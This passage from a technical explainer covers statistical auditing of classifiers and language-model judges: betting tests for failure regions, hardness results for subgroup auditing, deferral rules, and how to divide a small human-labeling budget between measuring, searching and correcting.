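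A right answer cancels about one and a half errors. In the running example's failure region, where a fifth of the answers are right, reaching the bar takes about 19 labels on average. Four right answers out of 20 give 1.4¹⁶ × 0.6⁴ = 28, which passes. Five right answers give 12, which fails, although the same result would pass the fixed test. This test is stricter because it allows stopping at any time.

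The auditor can move between groups without a Bonferroni correction because the losses from wrong guesses stay in the running total. These losses can be severe. If the classifier gives 20 right answers in a row on a group where it is no worse than chance, it would then have to make 40 consecutive errors for the total to reach the threshold.

Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing the initial stake among bets that start at different times. If the auditor divides it equally among the first 50 labels, 16 errors after those 20 right answers are enough to reach the bar. The auditor can also replace the fixed bet with one that adapts to the results. For example, a bet on the region's true accuracy of 20% would reach the bar after about 16 labels instead of 19.

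The definition of a failure mode allows any large enough set of inputs, including the set of all the classifier's mistakes. So if a deterministic classifier is wrong on more than a fraction ε of the inputs, the null hypothesis that it has no failure mode is false before the audit begins.

The bets are still informative because the auditor must choose each group before seeing the label. If every chosen group had accuracy of at least q, the evidence would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so reaching 20 is good evidence that at least one of the groups had accuracy below q. An auditor who has moved between several groups can't tell from this result which one it was, and still needs a separate test before sending a particular group to human reviewers.

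### The experiments

In their first experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated results on 448 science questions from GPQA. They set accuracy to at least 85% for biology and physics and lower for chemistry, then tested for groups with accuracy below 85%. In the most severe version, chemistry accuracy was between 25% and 40%.

The auditor did not know the subject of any question. After every label, it retrained a few neural networks to predict accuracy on a question from its text. If they predicted accuracy below the threshold for a large enough group of questions, the auditor sampled from the worst such group. Otherwise, it explored questions on which accuracy might be low. The version with both refinements found the weakness most often. An auditor told where the weakness was could confirm it with as few as 15 to 25 labels. When there was no weakness, no method falsely reported one in any of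 the 100 simulated audits.

The second experiment used a real language-model system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing, from clinical notes. Humans annotated 28 categories in each of 81 notes, and the system agreed with their annotations 88% of the time overall. Agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories, and 11 categories fell below the threshold of 83%. The auditor learned to sample less accurate categories more often (rank correlation of −0.84 between accuracy and sampling frequency). The version with both refinements again did best.

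These conditions were easier than those in the running example. Chemistry made up 42% of the GPQA questions and the weak categories made up 39% of the clinical data, while the failure region in the running example has a mass of only 5%. The thresholds were also far above chance. With the best possible bet, showing that a region with 20% accuracy is below 85% takes less than a fifth of the labels needed to show that it is below 50%. Even on the weakest chemistry questions, accuracy was 25%, which is chance for four options. The experiments therefore support the method for finding weak groups, but they do not show how many labels it needs to find a small failure region.

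### What a passed audit shows

Testing the auditor's null reverses the bets. With a separation of 0.2, each right answer now multiplies the evidence by 1.4 and each error multiplies it by 0.6. These bets can start only at label m. Zhou and colleagues prove that before then, no valid test can reject the auditor's null with probability above α, even when the null is false, because the auditor might still find a failure mode with the remaining labels. After that point, nine right answers in a row are enough to pass the audit. The two tests can run together without further correction because the two nulls cannot both be true.

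A pass shows that from label m onwards, the auditor was not always choosing groups below the threshold. This may be very weak evidence about the model. An auditor who drew random cases from the whole running example would see 91% accuracy and pass the classifier about a dozen labels after m, even though the failure region was still there. Similarly, in the GPQA experiment, auditors that followed a plan fixed in advance often passed models with a real weakness.

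Certifying the model requires knowing that the auditor would have found a failure mode if one existed. Zhou and colleagues express this requirement as asymptotic consistency. If a group with mass at least ε has accuracy below the threshold, the accuracy of the groups the auditor chooses must also settle below it as m grows. In the limit, a model then passes the audit if and only if it has no failure mode. This guarantee doesn't determine how large m must be for a particular classifier.

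A practical way to check an auditor is to give it classifiers with planted failure regions of the size that matters and count how often it finds them. If it finds 9 out of 10 with 200 labels each, then finding nothing in a new classifier after 200 labels is evidence that the classifier has no regions like the planted ones, but only weak evidence that it has no regions of other kinds.

A program that writes test questions may produce some kinds far more often than real users do. If the auditor finds a failure mode among the generated questions, its mass in real use may therefore be well below ε. Likewise, a pass applies only to the program's mix of questions.

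### Why no efficient auditor can catch everything

Checking each feature separately can miss a failure region, so an auditor might instead check every group that the available features can describe, in the hope of guaranteeing that it finds any such region. Kearns and colleagues give the example of a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. If race and sex are independent and evenly split, it accepts half of each sex and half of each race, yet it rejects every black woman.

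Computing time soon becomes a problem when checking combinations of features, because d yes/no attributes give 2ᵈ combinations, or about a million for 20 attributes. The number of labels needed to estimate all of them within an error of ε grows only linearly with d, as d/ε². Kearns and colleagues do not consider this a large obstacle, but it would be one on a small labeling budget, since 20 attributes and an error of 0.02 give 50,000 labels before any constant factor.

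The computing time is harder to reduce. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing a class of groups is equivalent to weak agnostic learning of the same class. Weak agnostic learning means finding a rule that predicts noisy answers slightly better than guessing, whenever the class contains such a rule, without assuming that any rule is perfect. Their proof concerns groups that receive positive answers, or false positives, at unusual rates. It also applies to errors if one treats "the classifier is wrong" as the answer to predict.

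In the running example, always predicting that the classifier is right is correct on 9,125 of the 10,000 cases. Predicting that it is wrong inside the failure region and right elsewhere is correct on 400 cases inside the region and 9,025 outside it, or 9,425 in total. When there are two possible answers, failure regions are exactly the groups on which predicting "wrong" is correct more often than predicting "right".

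Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm for weak agnostic learning always finishes in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size), even for simple classes such as combinations of yes/no attributes. This is a worst-case result. Ordinary learning methods often succeed on real data, and Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to audit groups defined by 18 attributes in a crime dataset. Short descriptions also avoid the difficulty, since a computer can easily check every combination of up to three features out of 20. But if a heuristic search over a rich class finds no region that is worse than chance, one may still exist.

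### Halfspaces and smoother groups

In *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024) study whether auditing becomes easy when the data is well behaved, with features that follow independent bell curves. Their groups are halfspaces, which contain every input whose weighted sum of features exceeds a threshold. They prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any useful audit of these groups, or even reliably tell whether an unfairly treated group exists. The proof assumes that learning with errors, a problem widely used in cryptography, is hard to solve.

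In this construction, the classifier's answers alternate in narrow stripes along a secret direction. Someone who knows the direction can place a threshold at the edge of a stripe and get a group with an unusual rate of positive answers. To anyone else, the answers are computationally indistinguishable from coin flips. Real classifiers are unlikely to make errors in this pattern, but an auditor whose guarantee covers every halfspace would have to detect it.

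Hsu and colleagues also give an algorithm for halfspaces with a threshold of zero, and it runs in polynomial time for any fixed error tolerance. But when the features are Gaussian with mean zero, each of these halfspaces contains exactly half of all inputs. A failure region in the running example can contain at most 17.5% of inputs, so it cannot be one of these halfspaces.

*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extends the hardness result to zero-threshold halfspaces. This is consistent with the earlier algorithm, because it rules out polynomial-time audits whose allowed error shrinks, even quite slowly, as the number of features grows, while the algorithm's allowed error stays fixed.

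Auditing can be easier when groups have gradual boundaries. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024) study audits of whether a classifier's stated probabilities match the frequencies of the correct answers in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*. With sharp thresholds on those probabilities, some of these audits are as hard as agnostically learning halfspaces. Replacing the thresholds with functions that change gradually makes the running time polynomial in the number of possible answers for any fixed error, though it still grows very quickly as the allowed error shrinks. The result is about calibration, but it suggests that an auditor may do better to score how well each case fits a description than to use a sharp boundary.

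### Limits on choosing labels cleverly

Unlimited computing power would not remove the need for labels. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proves a lower bound for auditors that choose their own queries. The paper studies differences in how a model treats several groups, and each query compares the model's outputs for one member of each group.

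Part of the bound comes from cases where each possible model differs from a reference model at only one place. An auditor has to check those places one by one, because checking one gives almost no information about the others. The number of queries must therefore grow with the number of such places, up to a limit of 1/(2ε), where ε is the error the audit allows. An auditor looking for a tiny failure region among many unrelated groups faces the same difficulty.

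Even after the auditor has found the right place, noise sets a minimum number of measurements. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) gives a lower bound for deciding whether a quantity is zero or γ from measurements whose noise has standard deviation σ. Keeping the combined probability of the two possible mistakes below 2δ takes at least on the order of (σ²/γ²) × ln(1/δ) measurements. The proof covers a case where every input is equally informative, so choosing inputs cleverly does not help there.

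The number of random labels needed inside a single region grows in much the same way. An accuracy of 45% is one-sixth as far from chance as an accuracy of 20%, so the formula predicts about 36 times as many labels. In the fixed test, the number rises from 20 to about 600, which is close to the prediction at about 30 times as many.

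## Dividing human labels between measuring, searching and correcting

A human label can improve an estimate of the classifier's overall accuracy, help reveal a failure region, or replace a wrong answer with the right one. Measuring accuracy requires inputs drawn at random, or at least with known probabilities. Searching for failure regions requires inputs from parts of the input space that nobody has checked or that look suspicious. Correcting answers requires inputs on which the classifier is probably wrong.

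If a randomly chosen case turns out to be an error, its label improves the accuracy estimate, gives an example to anyone searching for regions where the classifier does worse than chance, and corrects the classifier's answer. But no single way of choosing cases is best for all three purposes, so anyone with a small labeling budget has to divide it among them.

### What 500 labels can correct

Suppose people can label 500 of the 10,000 cases in the running example, and their labels are always correct. The classifier initially gets 875 of the 10,000 cases wrong. Labelling 500 random cases corrects about 44 of these errors (8.75% of 500), while labelling the 500 cases in the failure region corrects 400.

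Without human labels, even a very large vote leaves about 500 errors, nearly all in the region. If people label the region and the classifier votes five times on every other case, about 11 errors remain, or about two with seven votes.

This assumes someone knows exactly which cases belong to the region. Suppose instead that a detector flags 500 cases and only half of them are in the region. People then correct 0.8 × 250 = 200 errors inside the region and about 12 outside it, or 212 in total. Finding the region also uses labels. In the last two rows of the table, the search takes an assumed 200 random labels, which leaves 300 for confirming the region and correcting answers.

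| Use of the 500 labels | Errors people correct | Errors left without voting | Errors left with five votes on each unlabelled case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0 | 875 | 482 |
| 500 random cases | 44 | 831 | 458 |
| The whole region | 400 | 475 | 11 |
| 500 flagged cases, half inside the region | 212 | 663 | 246 |
| 200 random cases, then 300 in the region | 258 | 617 | 190 |
| 200 random cases, then 300 flagged cases, half inside the region | 145 | 730 | 331 |

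Even the last plan corrects more than three times as many errors as random labelling. Searching with random labels carries little risk, because those labels correct errors at the usual rate. If the search finds nothing, people can use the rest of the budget to label random cases and still correct about 44 errors. If it succeeds and similar cases keep arriving, people can use the same description to find the next 500 cases in the region without another search.

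The flagged group in the last row has an error rate of 42.5%, so it is not a failure region. It is still a good place to spend labels, because each hundred labels there correct about 42 errors instead of nine.

### When to ask a person

Deferral means sending a case to a person instead of accepting the classifier's answer. Let e be the probability that the classifier's answer is wrong, h the probability that the person's answer is wrong, L the loss from a wrong answer and c the cost of a label. Accepting the classifier's answer has an expected loss of eL, and asking a person costs hL + c. It is therefore worth asking when

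(e − h) × L > c.

If people are always right, the rule reduces to e > c/L. For example, if a wrong answer costs $20 and a label costs $2, people should label every case with an error rate above 10%. That includes the failure region and the half-accurate flagged group, but not the ordinary cases. At $0.50 per label, the threshold falls to 2.5% and even ordinary cases qualify. However, five votes reduce the error rate on ordinary cases to 0.12%, so they no longer qualify. So e should be the error rate of the final answer, after any voting.

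Chance level does not appear in the rule. It matters for voting, but deferral depends only on how much loss a label would prevent.

With a fixed budget, people should work through cases in order of expected saving per dollar, largest first, until the money runs out. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) similarly argues that review priority should depend on how likely an answer is to be wrong, whether review can fix it, how much harm it would do and what the review costs. On the paper's benchmark, ranking by all four factors did about as well as ranking by risk alone on one measure and better on another. This result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can fix.

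### Why review and extra votes need different cases

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, compare two uses of a fixed budget: sending answers to a person, and sampling the model again to take a majority vote. For human review, they relate the share of errors that reviewers catch to the error rate among the answers nobody reviews:

remaining error rate = original error rate × (1 − share of errors caught) / (1 − share of answers reviewed).

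In the running example, reviewing the failure region, which holds 5% of the cases, catches 46% of the errors. The error rate among the remaining cases is then 8.75% × 0.54 / 0.95 = 5%. Reviewing a random 5% of cases instead would catch 5% of the errors on average and leave the error rate among the rest at 8.75%.

Extra votes help only if they turn a wrong answer into a right one, and they can do the reverse. Going from one vote to five raises accuracy by 4.9 percentage points on ordinary cases and lowers it by 14.2 points inside the region. A perfect detector of the region would therefore be ideal for choosing which cases humans review, but using it to choose which cases get more votes would lower accuracy.

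Gulati and Wunder also show why a good overall ranking of answers is not enough. AUROC, the ranking measure used earlier, depends on the average share of errors caught across all review budgets, so it gives reviewing 80% of answers as much weight as reviewing 5%. For one model on school mathematics problems, two signals had AUROCs too close to separate, but one caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors than the other at a 5% budget.

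The better signal was a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled answers to predict errors from the model's internal activations. The other signal was the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether its answer was right. Across three open models and two mathematics datasets, the probe caught 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors at a 5% budget. It did worse when trained on answers from the other dataset, so it needs labels from the task at hand.

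### Learning when to defer

The deferral rule requires an estimate of the classifier's error rate on each case, and the simplest approach uses the classifier's confidence. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) studies cascades, in which each model passes an input to the next unless its confidence is high enough. This needs no extra training and often works about as well as more elaborate methods. But a confidence threshold doesn't account for whether the next model, or a person, would do better. As the earlier threshold example showed, it can also fail to defer most of the confident errors in a failure region.

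*Confidently Wrong* (2026) measured this problem on financial questions. When reviewers could check 20% of answers, signals based on the model's output caught 7% to 25% of its confident errors. Random checks would catch 20%, so the weakest of these signals were worse than choosing at random. Probes of the model's internal states caught 26% to 40%.

Learned deferral trains the deferral rule on examples of people's decisions. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier together with a rejector, which decides when to defer. Their training loss treats deferral as one more possible answer and rewards the system for answering correctly and for deferring on examples that the expert got right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the system learns to defer when the expert is more likely to be right than its own best answer.

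This training requires the expert's decisions as well as the correct answers. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) points out that earlier work generally assumes these are already available or free to collect. Someone with 500 labels has to take the training examples out of those 500. If a confirmed region has a short description, the rule "defer everything that fits it" needs far fewer labels.

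A person can sometimes help more by giving the model information than by taking over the whole case. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which a model has a patient's vital signs and only a doctor can obtain the patient's oral history. Neither source is useful alone, so no deferral rule can exceed 50% accuracy. A model that receives the doctor's information as an extra input can do better.

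### A deferral rule that learns during review

A deferral rule can also improve as people label cases. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, using the records of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. GPT-5-mini decided whether each change of drugs began a new "line" of treatment, a judgment that depends on why the doctor made the change. Clinicians had already decided every case, so the researchers could simulate reviewing the cases in different orders.

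The model's 56 errors clustered by type of change. Changes involving a stem-cell transplant made up 8.7% of the total and 34% of the errors. Switches to a different class of drug made up 62.6% of the total but only 5.4% of the errors.

The method groups similar changes and estimates the probability that a clinician would overturn a given call as

(e + 4π) / (n + 4),

where n is the number of similar calls that clinicians have reviewed, e is the number they overturned and π is a starting estimate from how they usually decide that type of change. If π is 30% and clinicians have overturned 6 of 10 similar calls, the estimate is (6 + 1.2) / 14, or 51%. The method multiplies the probabilities that each of a patient's calls is right, and clinicians next review the patients with the lowest products.

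Oni and colleagues measured how many patients clinicians had to review before unreviewed patients with at least one wrong call made up only 5% of the group. Their method required reviewing 44.6% of patients, compared with 62.2% in order of the model's stated confidence and 81.9% in random order. A perfect ranking would have required 29.8%. The method saved labels even though the evidence does not establish a failure region. On one of the hardest types of change, repeating a particular pair of drugs, the model was wrong 8 times out of 17, slightly better than chance.

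### What targeted review achieved in the ACT study

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ACT as Human*, used human review to produce training data. In their method, ACT, one language model labels every item and a critic model estimates the probability that each label is wrong. People then check the labels most likely to be wrong. *ACT as Human* reports tests on six datasets covering images, short texts and questions about medical scans.

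In the main test, GPT-4o both labelled the items and critiqued the labels. Lin and colleagues set the human budget equal to GPT-4o's error rate, so that people could have fixed every mistake if the critic had been perfect. Budgets ranged from 9.6% to 33.8% of the items. They then trained a smaller model on the resulting labels and compared its accuracy with that of the same model trained only on human labels.

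The gap was between 0.1 and 1.7 percentage points on five datasets and 3.3 points on the sixth. Training on GPT-4o's labels alone left gaps of 2.9 to 10.2 points, so human review closed 60% to 99% of the gap with roughly two thirds to nine tenths fewer human labels. These results are strong evidence that targeted review can produce good training data, but they do not measure how many wrong labels people caught. A model can learn well from data that still contains some errors, even if most of the labels in one small group of examples are wrong.

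The critic usually worked best when it was a different model from the labeller. This fits the earlier evidence on checking one model with another.

Lin and colleagues also compared ways of using the critic's estimates to choose items for human review. One method picked items at random, with probability proportional to their estimated error, and then gave more weight to those that had been unlikely to be picked. On photographs of cars, this produced a model with 11.5% accuracy, because a few items with very low probabilities received very large weights. Reviewing the items with the highest estimated error gave 86.0%, close to the 87.9% from human labels alone.

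A strict cut-off works well for correction, but it gives unsuspicious items no chance of review. Someone measuring accuracy needs to know how many errors remain among those items, and can't work that out from the reviewed ones.

### Reversing the classifier's answers

People can sometimes correct a failure region without labelling every case. If there are only two possible answers and the classifier is wrong on 80% of the region's cases, the opposite answer is right on 80% of them. Reversing every answer in the running example's region cuts its errors from 400 to 100. This requires labels only for finding and confirming the region.

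Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, make a similar argument about paying for expert advice. Their example is a weather model that follows daily temperature changes but consistently forecasts too high. Its forecasts may not be worth the fee until someone subtracts the bias. Their algorithm learns how to correct each expert and buys an answer if the corrected answer is likely to reduce the loss by more than the fee. In tests on four data streams, the algorithm had lower costs than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged.

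Reversal also makes voting useful again if the classifier has an 80% chance of error on every case in the region. The majority of five votes is then wrong on 94.2% of the cases, so reversing it leaves about 29 errors in 500 cases. But if the classifier is always wrong on 400 cases and always right on the other 100, voting changes nothing and reversal still leaves 100 errors.

Reversing the classifier's answers can increase errors if the description of the region also covers too many ordinary cases. Suppose it covers all 500 cases in the region and 500 ordinary ones. The classifier makes 400 + 25 = 425 errors, and reversing its answers would produce 100 + 475 = 575. With these error rates, reversal reduces errors only if more than 60% of the cases that fit the description are inside the region.

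The classifier's error rate in the region can also change. If a new version has an error rate of only 30% there, still reversing its answers raises the number of errors from 150 to 350. Montreuil and colleagues' algorithm can adjust because it receives the true outcome after every prediction, but someone who reverses a classifier's answers usually doesn't. People should therefore keep labelling a small random sample of the reversed cases, and stop reversing if the classifier's own error rate is no longer clearly above 50%.

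When the region's boundary is doubtful, deferring to a human is much safer than reversing the classifier's answer, because an unnecessary reversal usually turns a right answer into a wrong one that nobody checks, while an unnecessary deferral only wastes a label. With more than two possible answers, reversal also requires knowing which answer to substitute.

### Choosing cases to measure accuracy

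To estimate overall accuracy, one can divide the inputs into groups, label a random sample from each and average the results according to the groups' sizes. If group k contains a share Wₖ of the inputs and receives nₖ labels, the variance of the estimate is

Σ Wₖ²σₖ² / nₖ,

where σₖ is the standard deviation of the results within the group. For right and wrong answers with error rate p, this is √(p(1 − p)). Adding one label to group k lowers the variance by about Wₖ²σₖ² / nₖ². The best division makes this benefit equal in every group, since otherwise moving a label from one group to another would help. The number of labels in each group should therefore be proportional to Wₖσₖ. This is Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934.

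In the running example, the product is 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.020 for the failure region and 0.95 × 0.218 = 0.207 for the other cases, so the region should get 0.020 / 0.227, or about 9%, of the labels. Out of 500 labels, 44 would go to the region if the goal is measurement, and all 500 if the goal is correction.

The difference arises because the number of labels needed for measurement depends on how unpredictable the results are, not how bad they are. A region with 20% error would get the same number of labels as one with 80% error. A region with 100% error would need only a few labels to measure, yet it is the best place for corrections.

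Neyman allocation brings only a small gain here. With 500 labels on random cases, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 2.5 percentage points. Averaging the two groups separately reduces it to 2.02 points, and then using Neyman allocation to move labels into the region reduces it only to 1.99.

*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several language-model judges with different prices. For each item, the best judge is the one with the lowest product of price and variance. This assumes that every judge's scores are correct on average. A cheap judge that repeats the same wrong score has almost no variance, so the rule would select it.

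Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) make a similar assumption in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* when they divide repeated calls to a single judge. They give each item calls in proportion to the variance of its scores and need about half as many calls as the closest practical alternative. In the running example, a case in the failure region would get 3.4 times as many calls as an ordinary case, but those calls would only give a more precise estimate of an answer that is usually wrong.

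### Using human labels to correct a model's average

Prediction-powered inference uses a few human labels to remove the bias from an average of many model labels. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for an unknown share of the 10,000 cases, and the classifier answers yes on 53% of them. People label 500 random cases and find that the right answer is yes on 51%, while the classifier answered yes on 54% of the same 500. The classifier overstates the share by about 3 points, so the corrected estimate is 50%.

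The correction works whatever kinds of mistake the classifier makes. A failure region doesn't bias the estimate, because people label a random sample of inputs, which includes the region in proportion to its size. But the estimate is precise only if the classifier's answers closely follow people's answers.

Active inference is also a way to choose which inputs people label. Each input goes to a person with probability π, which is usually higher where the model seems less reliable. If G is the model's label and H is the human one, an input contributes G to the average when no person labels it and G + (H − G)/π when someone does. A correction with a one in ten chance of being included therefore counts ten times, which keeps the average unbiased as long as every input has some chance of review.

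Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the cheapest way to combine the two kinds of label. If all inputs have the same chance of human review, the best chance is

√[(c_G / c_H) × M / (V − M)],

where c_G and c_H are the costs of a model label and a human label, M is the average squared difference between them and V is the variance of the human labels. If M is close to V or larger, the model labels are no help and people should label everything. For active inference, the M in the numerator becomes the expected squared difference on the input in question, up to a maximum chance of 100%.

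If half the right answers in the running example are yes and a human label costs 100 times as much as a model label, V is 0.25 and M is 0.0875. The best uniform rate of human labeling is then 7.3%, which gives the same precision as human labels alone at 45% of the cost. Under the active rule, humans label 22% of the cases in the failure region and 5.5% of the others, which lowers the cost to 35%.

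These savings require knowing where the model is unreliable. If people used the classifier's confidence to choose which cases to label, and the classifier was very confident inside the region, they might label only 1% of the cases there. The estimate would still be unbiased, but its variance would be about four times as large, because each of the few errors found in the region would count a hundred times. Setting a minimum chance of review for every input limits this increase.

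Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method by estimating how often people on the website Chatbot Arena would prefer GPT-4's answers to Claude 2.1's. To reach a typical error of five percentage points, it needed about 40% of the usual budget. The "expensive" labels in this test came from repeated calls to Gemini 1.5 Flash, not from people. On a question-answering dataset with real human labels, combining those labels with the cheap model's still helped, but active selection was only slightly better than random selection. The method estimated poorly where the cheap model was unreliable, and perfect estimates would often have saved much more.

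### How many human labels measurement needs

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the same method into a way of planning a study. Let n* be the number of human labels that would be enough without a model, N the number of model labels, and R² the share of the variation in human labels that the model's labels explain. The number of human labels required is

n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²).

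If n* is 200 and R² is 0.7, then 2,000 model labels reduce the number of human labels needed to 65. With a budget of 100 human labels, 400 model labels are enough. However many model labels are used, at least n*(1 − R²) human labels are needed, which is 60 here.

In the running example with balanced answers, R² is about 0.68, so 165 human labels together with the classifier's 10,000 answers estimate the share of yes answers as precisely as 500 human labels alone. The main difficulty is that R² has to be estimated from a pilot study, and an overestimate will leave the main study with too few human labels.

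Kim also considers giving more human labels to groups on which the model is less reliable. This saved up to 12.9% of the human labels when R² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, but only about 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3. These figures are consistent with the small gain from Neyman allocation in the running example.

Kim's calculation fixes the sample size in advance. The method in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lets people check the estimate after every label and stop when it is precise enough. Like the betting tests in the previous section, it remains valid whenever they stop. It learns from earlier labels how to predict the next one, and gives each case a chance of review proportional to the remaining uncertainty. In the running example, it would learn that the classifier is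 usually wrong in the failure region and adjust for this, so the region's share of labels would again be about 9%.

They used it to measure how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with human preferences on Chatbot Arena, with labels from three cheaper models as a guide. It needed about 870 human labels to reach a 95% interval 10 points wide, 21% fewer than the 1,100 needed by the best competing method. On datasets of political articles and misleading headlines, it needed 15% and 17% fewer labels to reach the same width.

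Being able to stop at any time requires more human labels. The agreement rate was about 62%, so a random sample of fixed size, with about 360 human labels, would give an interval of the same width without any model labels. Gao and colleagues' method makes sense when nobody can choose the sample size in advance, or when people want to watch the results as they arrive.

In one simulation, Gao and colleagues made all the model judges fail together on about 8% of cases. The intervals remained valid because their validity comes from the random choice of cases, not from the judges' accuracy, and they still required fewer human labels than those of competing methods. Another simulation tested simpler ways of choosing cases for people to label. Choosing the cases on which the judges were least certain was no better than choosing at random. Choosing those on which they disagreed was much worse for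 measuring an average, though disagreement can still be a good reason to look for an error.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives up unbiased estimates to reduce the typical error in measuring how closely a judge's scores correlate with people's. The method draws 20 random subsets of the dataset and computes the judge's agreement with other models on each. People then label the subset where that agreement is closest to its value on the whole dataset. Across 15 datasets, this needed 32.5% fewer human labels than random selection. The method assumes that a subset which represents the judge's agreement with other models also represents its agreement with people. If the other models share the judge's failure region, their scores can't be used to check whether the subset contains enough cases from it.

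### Sharing one budget

Labels used for correction can also help measure overall accuracy if they are kept separate from the random labels. In the running example, labeling only the failure region gives an apparent accuracy of 20% and no information about the other 9,500 cases. Under the plan with 200 random labels followed by 300 in the region, about 190 of the random labels fall outside it. Averaging the accuracies inside and outside the region, weighted by the true number of cases in each, gives an overall accuracy with a margin of error of about 3.0 percentage points.

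Using all 500 labels on random cases would reduce the margin to 2.5 points but correct only 44 errors instead of 258. Most people would accept the slightly wider margin to correct more errors. If the random labels also helped to draw the region's boundary, the estimate may be a little too favourable to the classifier, so here too it is best to set some aside until the search is over.

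## Checking for regions where the human labels are wrong

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that people's labels are right, but people have failure regions too. On inputs that most people get wrong, asking more people makes the wrong label more certain, just as running a classifier more times does on inputs it usually gets wrong.

The annotators mentioned earlier probably made this kind of error when they missed comments that referred to scripture but not to Christianity. Anyone who looks only for the obvious words will miss the same comments.

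### How wrong labels distort the search

Suppose there are two possible answers, the classifier's accuracy in a region is a, and people's accuracy there is q. If their mistakes within the region are independent, the classifier matches the human label on aq + (1 − a)(1 − q) of the cases. This share is the classifier's apparent accuracy, and it satisfies

apparent accuracy − ½ = (2q − 1) × (a − ½).

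When q is above one half, people's mistakes pull the apparent accuracy towards 50% but never past it, so a failure region still looks like one. When q is below one half, the apparent accuracy is on the opposite side of 50% from the true accuracy, so failure regions look like places where the classifier does well, and vice versa.

| People's accuracy on each case | Labels per case | Apparent accuracy if the classifier is right 20% of the time | Apparent accuracy if it is right 95% of the time |
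|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 26% | 86% |
| 90% | 5, majority taken | 21% | 94% |
| 20% | 1 | 68% | 23% |
| 20% | 5, majority taken | 77% | 10% |

The extra labels move the apparent accuracy towards the truth in the second row and away from it in the fourth. Collecting new labels from the same people does not prevent this error. If the classifier is right 95% of the time but people are right only 20% of the time, the twenty-label test described earlier will wrongly report a failure region about 70% of the time. Reversing the classifier's answers there would make most of them wrong.

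The formula also assumes that people and the classifier don't tend to err on the same cases. If a misleading feature causes both to err on exactly the same cases, they always agree and the classifier's apparent accuracy is 100%.

### Checks on the people who label

The most direct check is to include cases whose answers are known from another source, without telling the labellers which cases they are. The answer might come from a later event, such as a biopsy, or from how someone built the case, such as by inserting an error into a contract. The earlier tests for whether a classifier does worse than chance then work equally well on the labellers.

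Checking the human labels in a suspected region requires cases from that region whose correct answers are known. A few dozen such cases spread over all inputs are enough to catch a careless labeller but not to find a subject that careful people misjudge. Cases with known answers also tend to be easier than the rest, so good results on them are weaker evidence than bad ones.

Another check is to give a random sample of the labelled cases to experts with more time. The earlier methods for finding regions and correcting averages then apply unchanged, with the ordinary labels in place of the classifier's outputs and the expert labels in place of the correct answers. This check misses any mistake that the experts also make.

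Comparing labels from groups with different knowledge can catch some of those mistakes. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another would misjudge a case. With five people from each group, the two majorities disagree on 89% of such cases. On ordinary cases, where 5% of each group errs, they disagree on about 0.2%. Extra labels from each group are therefore useful even where human labels are often wrong, because they make the difference between the groups easier to detect. Pooling all ten people's labels would hide that difference, since the majority vote would be right only about half the time. The comparison doesn't show which group is right, so an expert or outside source is still needed to settle the disputed cases.

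Collecting each group's labels before anyone discusses them is safer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied judges who started with a true or a false belief about an unfamiliar technology. When panels of similar judges deliberated, judges in the minority who were right abandoned their answers more often than those who were wrong corrected theirs, even though the ones who were right had been more confident. In diverse panels, judges in the minority changed their answers more often when they were wrong than when they were right.

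### One label on more cases, or several labels on fewer

A fixed budget can buy one label on each of 900 cases or three labels on each of 300. Dorner and Hardt prove in *Don't Label Twice* (2024) that one label per case is better for finding the more accurate of two binary classifiers, provided the budget is large enough. They also checked nearly five billion combinations of accuracies and sample sizes numerically and found no real exception at smaller sizes.

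A rough argument suggests that, with a fixed number of labels, it is better to label more cases once than to take the majority of three labels per case. Each case scores +1 if its label supports only the better classifier, −1 if it supports only the worse one, and 0 if the two classifiers agree. If the better classifier leads by g in true accuracy and labels are right with probability q, the average score is (2q − 1)g. A standard bound on the chance of picking the wrong classifier gets smaller as the product of the number of cases and the square of this average grows. Taking the majority of three labels raises 2q − 1 by a factor of at most 1.5, so its square rises by a factor of at most 2.25. But it leaves only a third as many cases, so the product falls to at most 0.75 of its original value.

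The theorem assumes that on every case a label is more likely to be right than wrong. Dorner and Hardt define the correct answer as the one a majority of the whole crowd of labellers would give, so in their model the crowd cannot have a failure region. That definition is reasonable when the aim is to match the crowd's opinion. But if the correct answer doesn't depend on the crowd's opinion, the assumption can fail, and then neither plan works.

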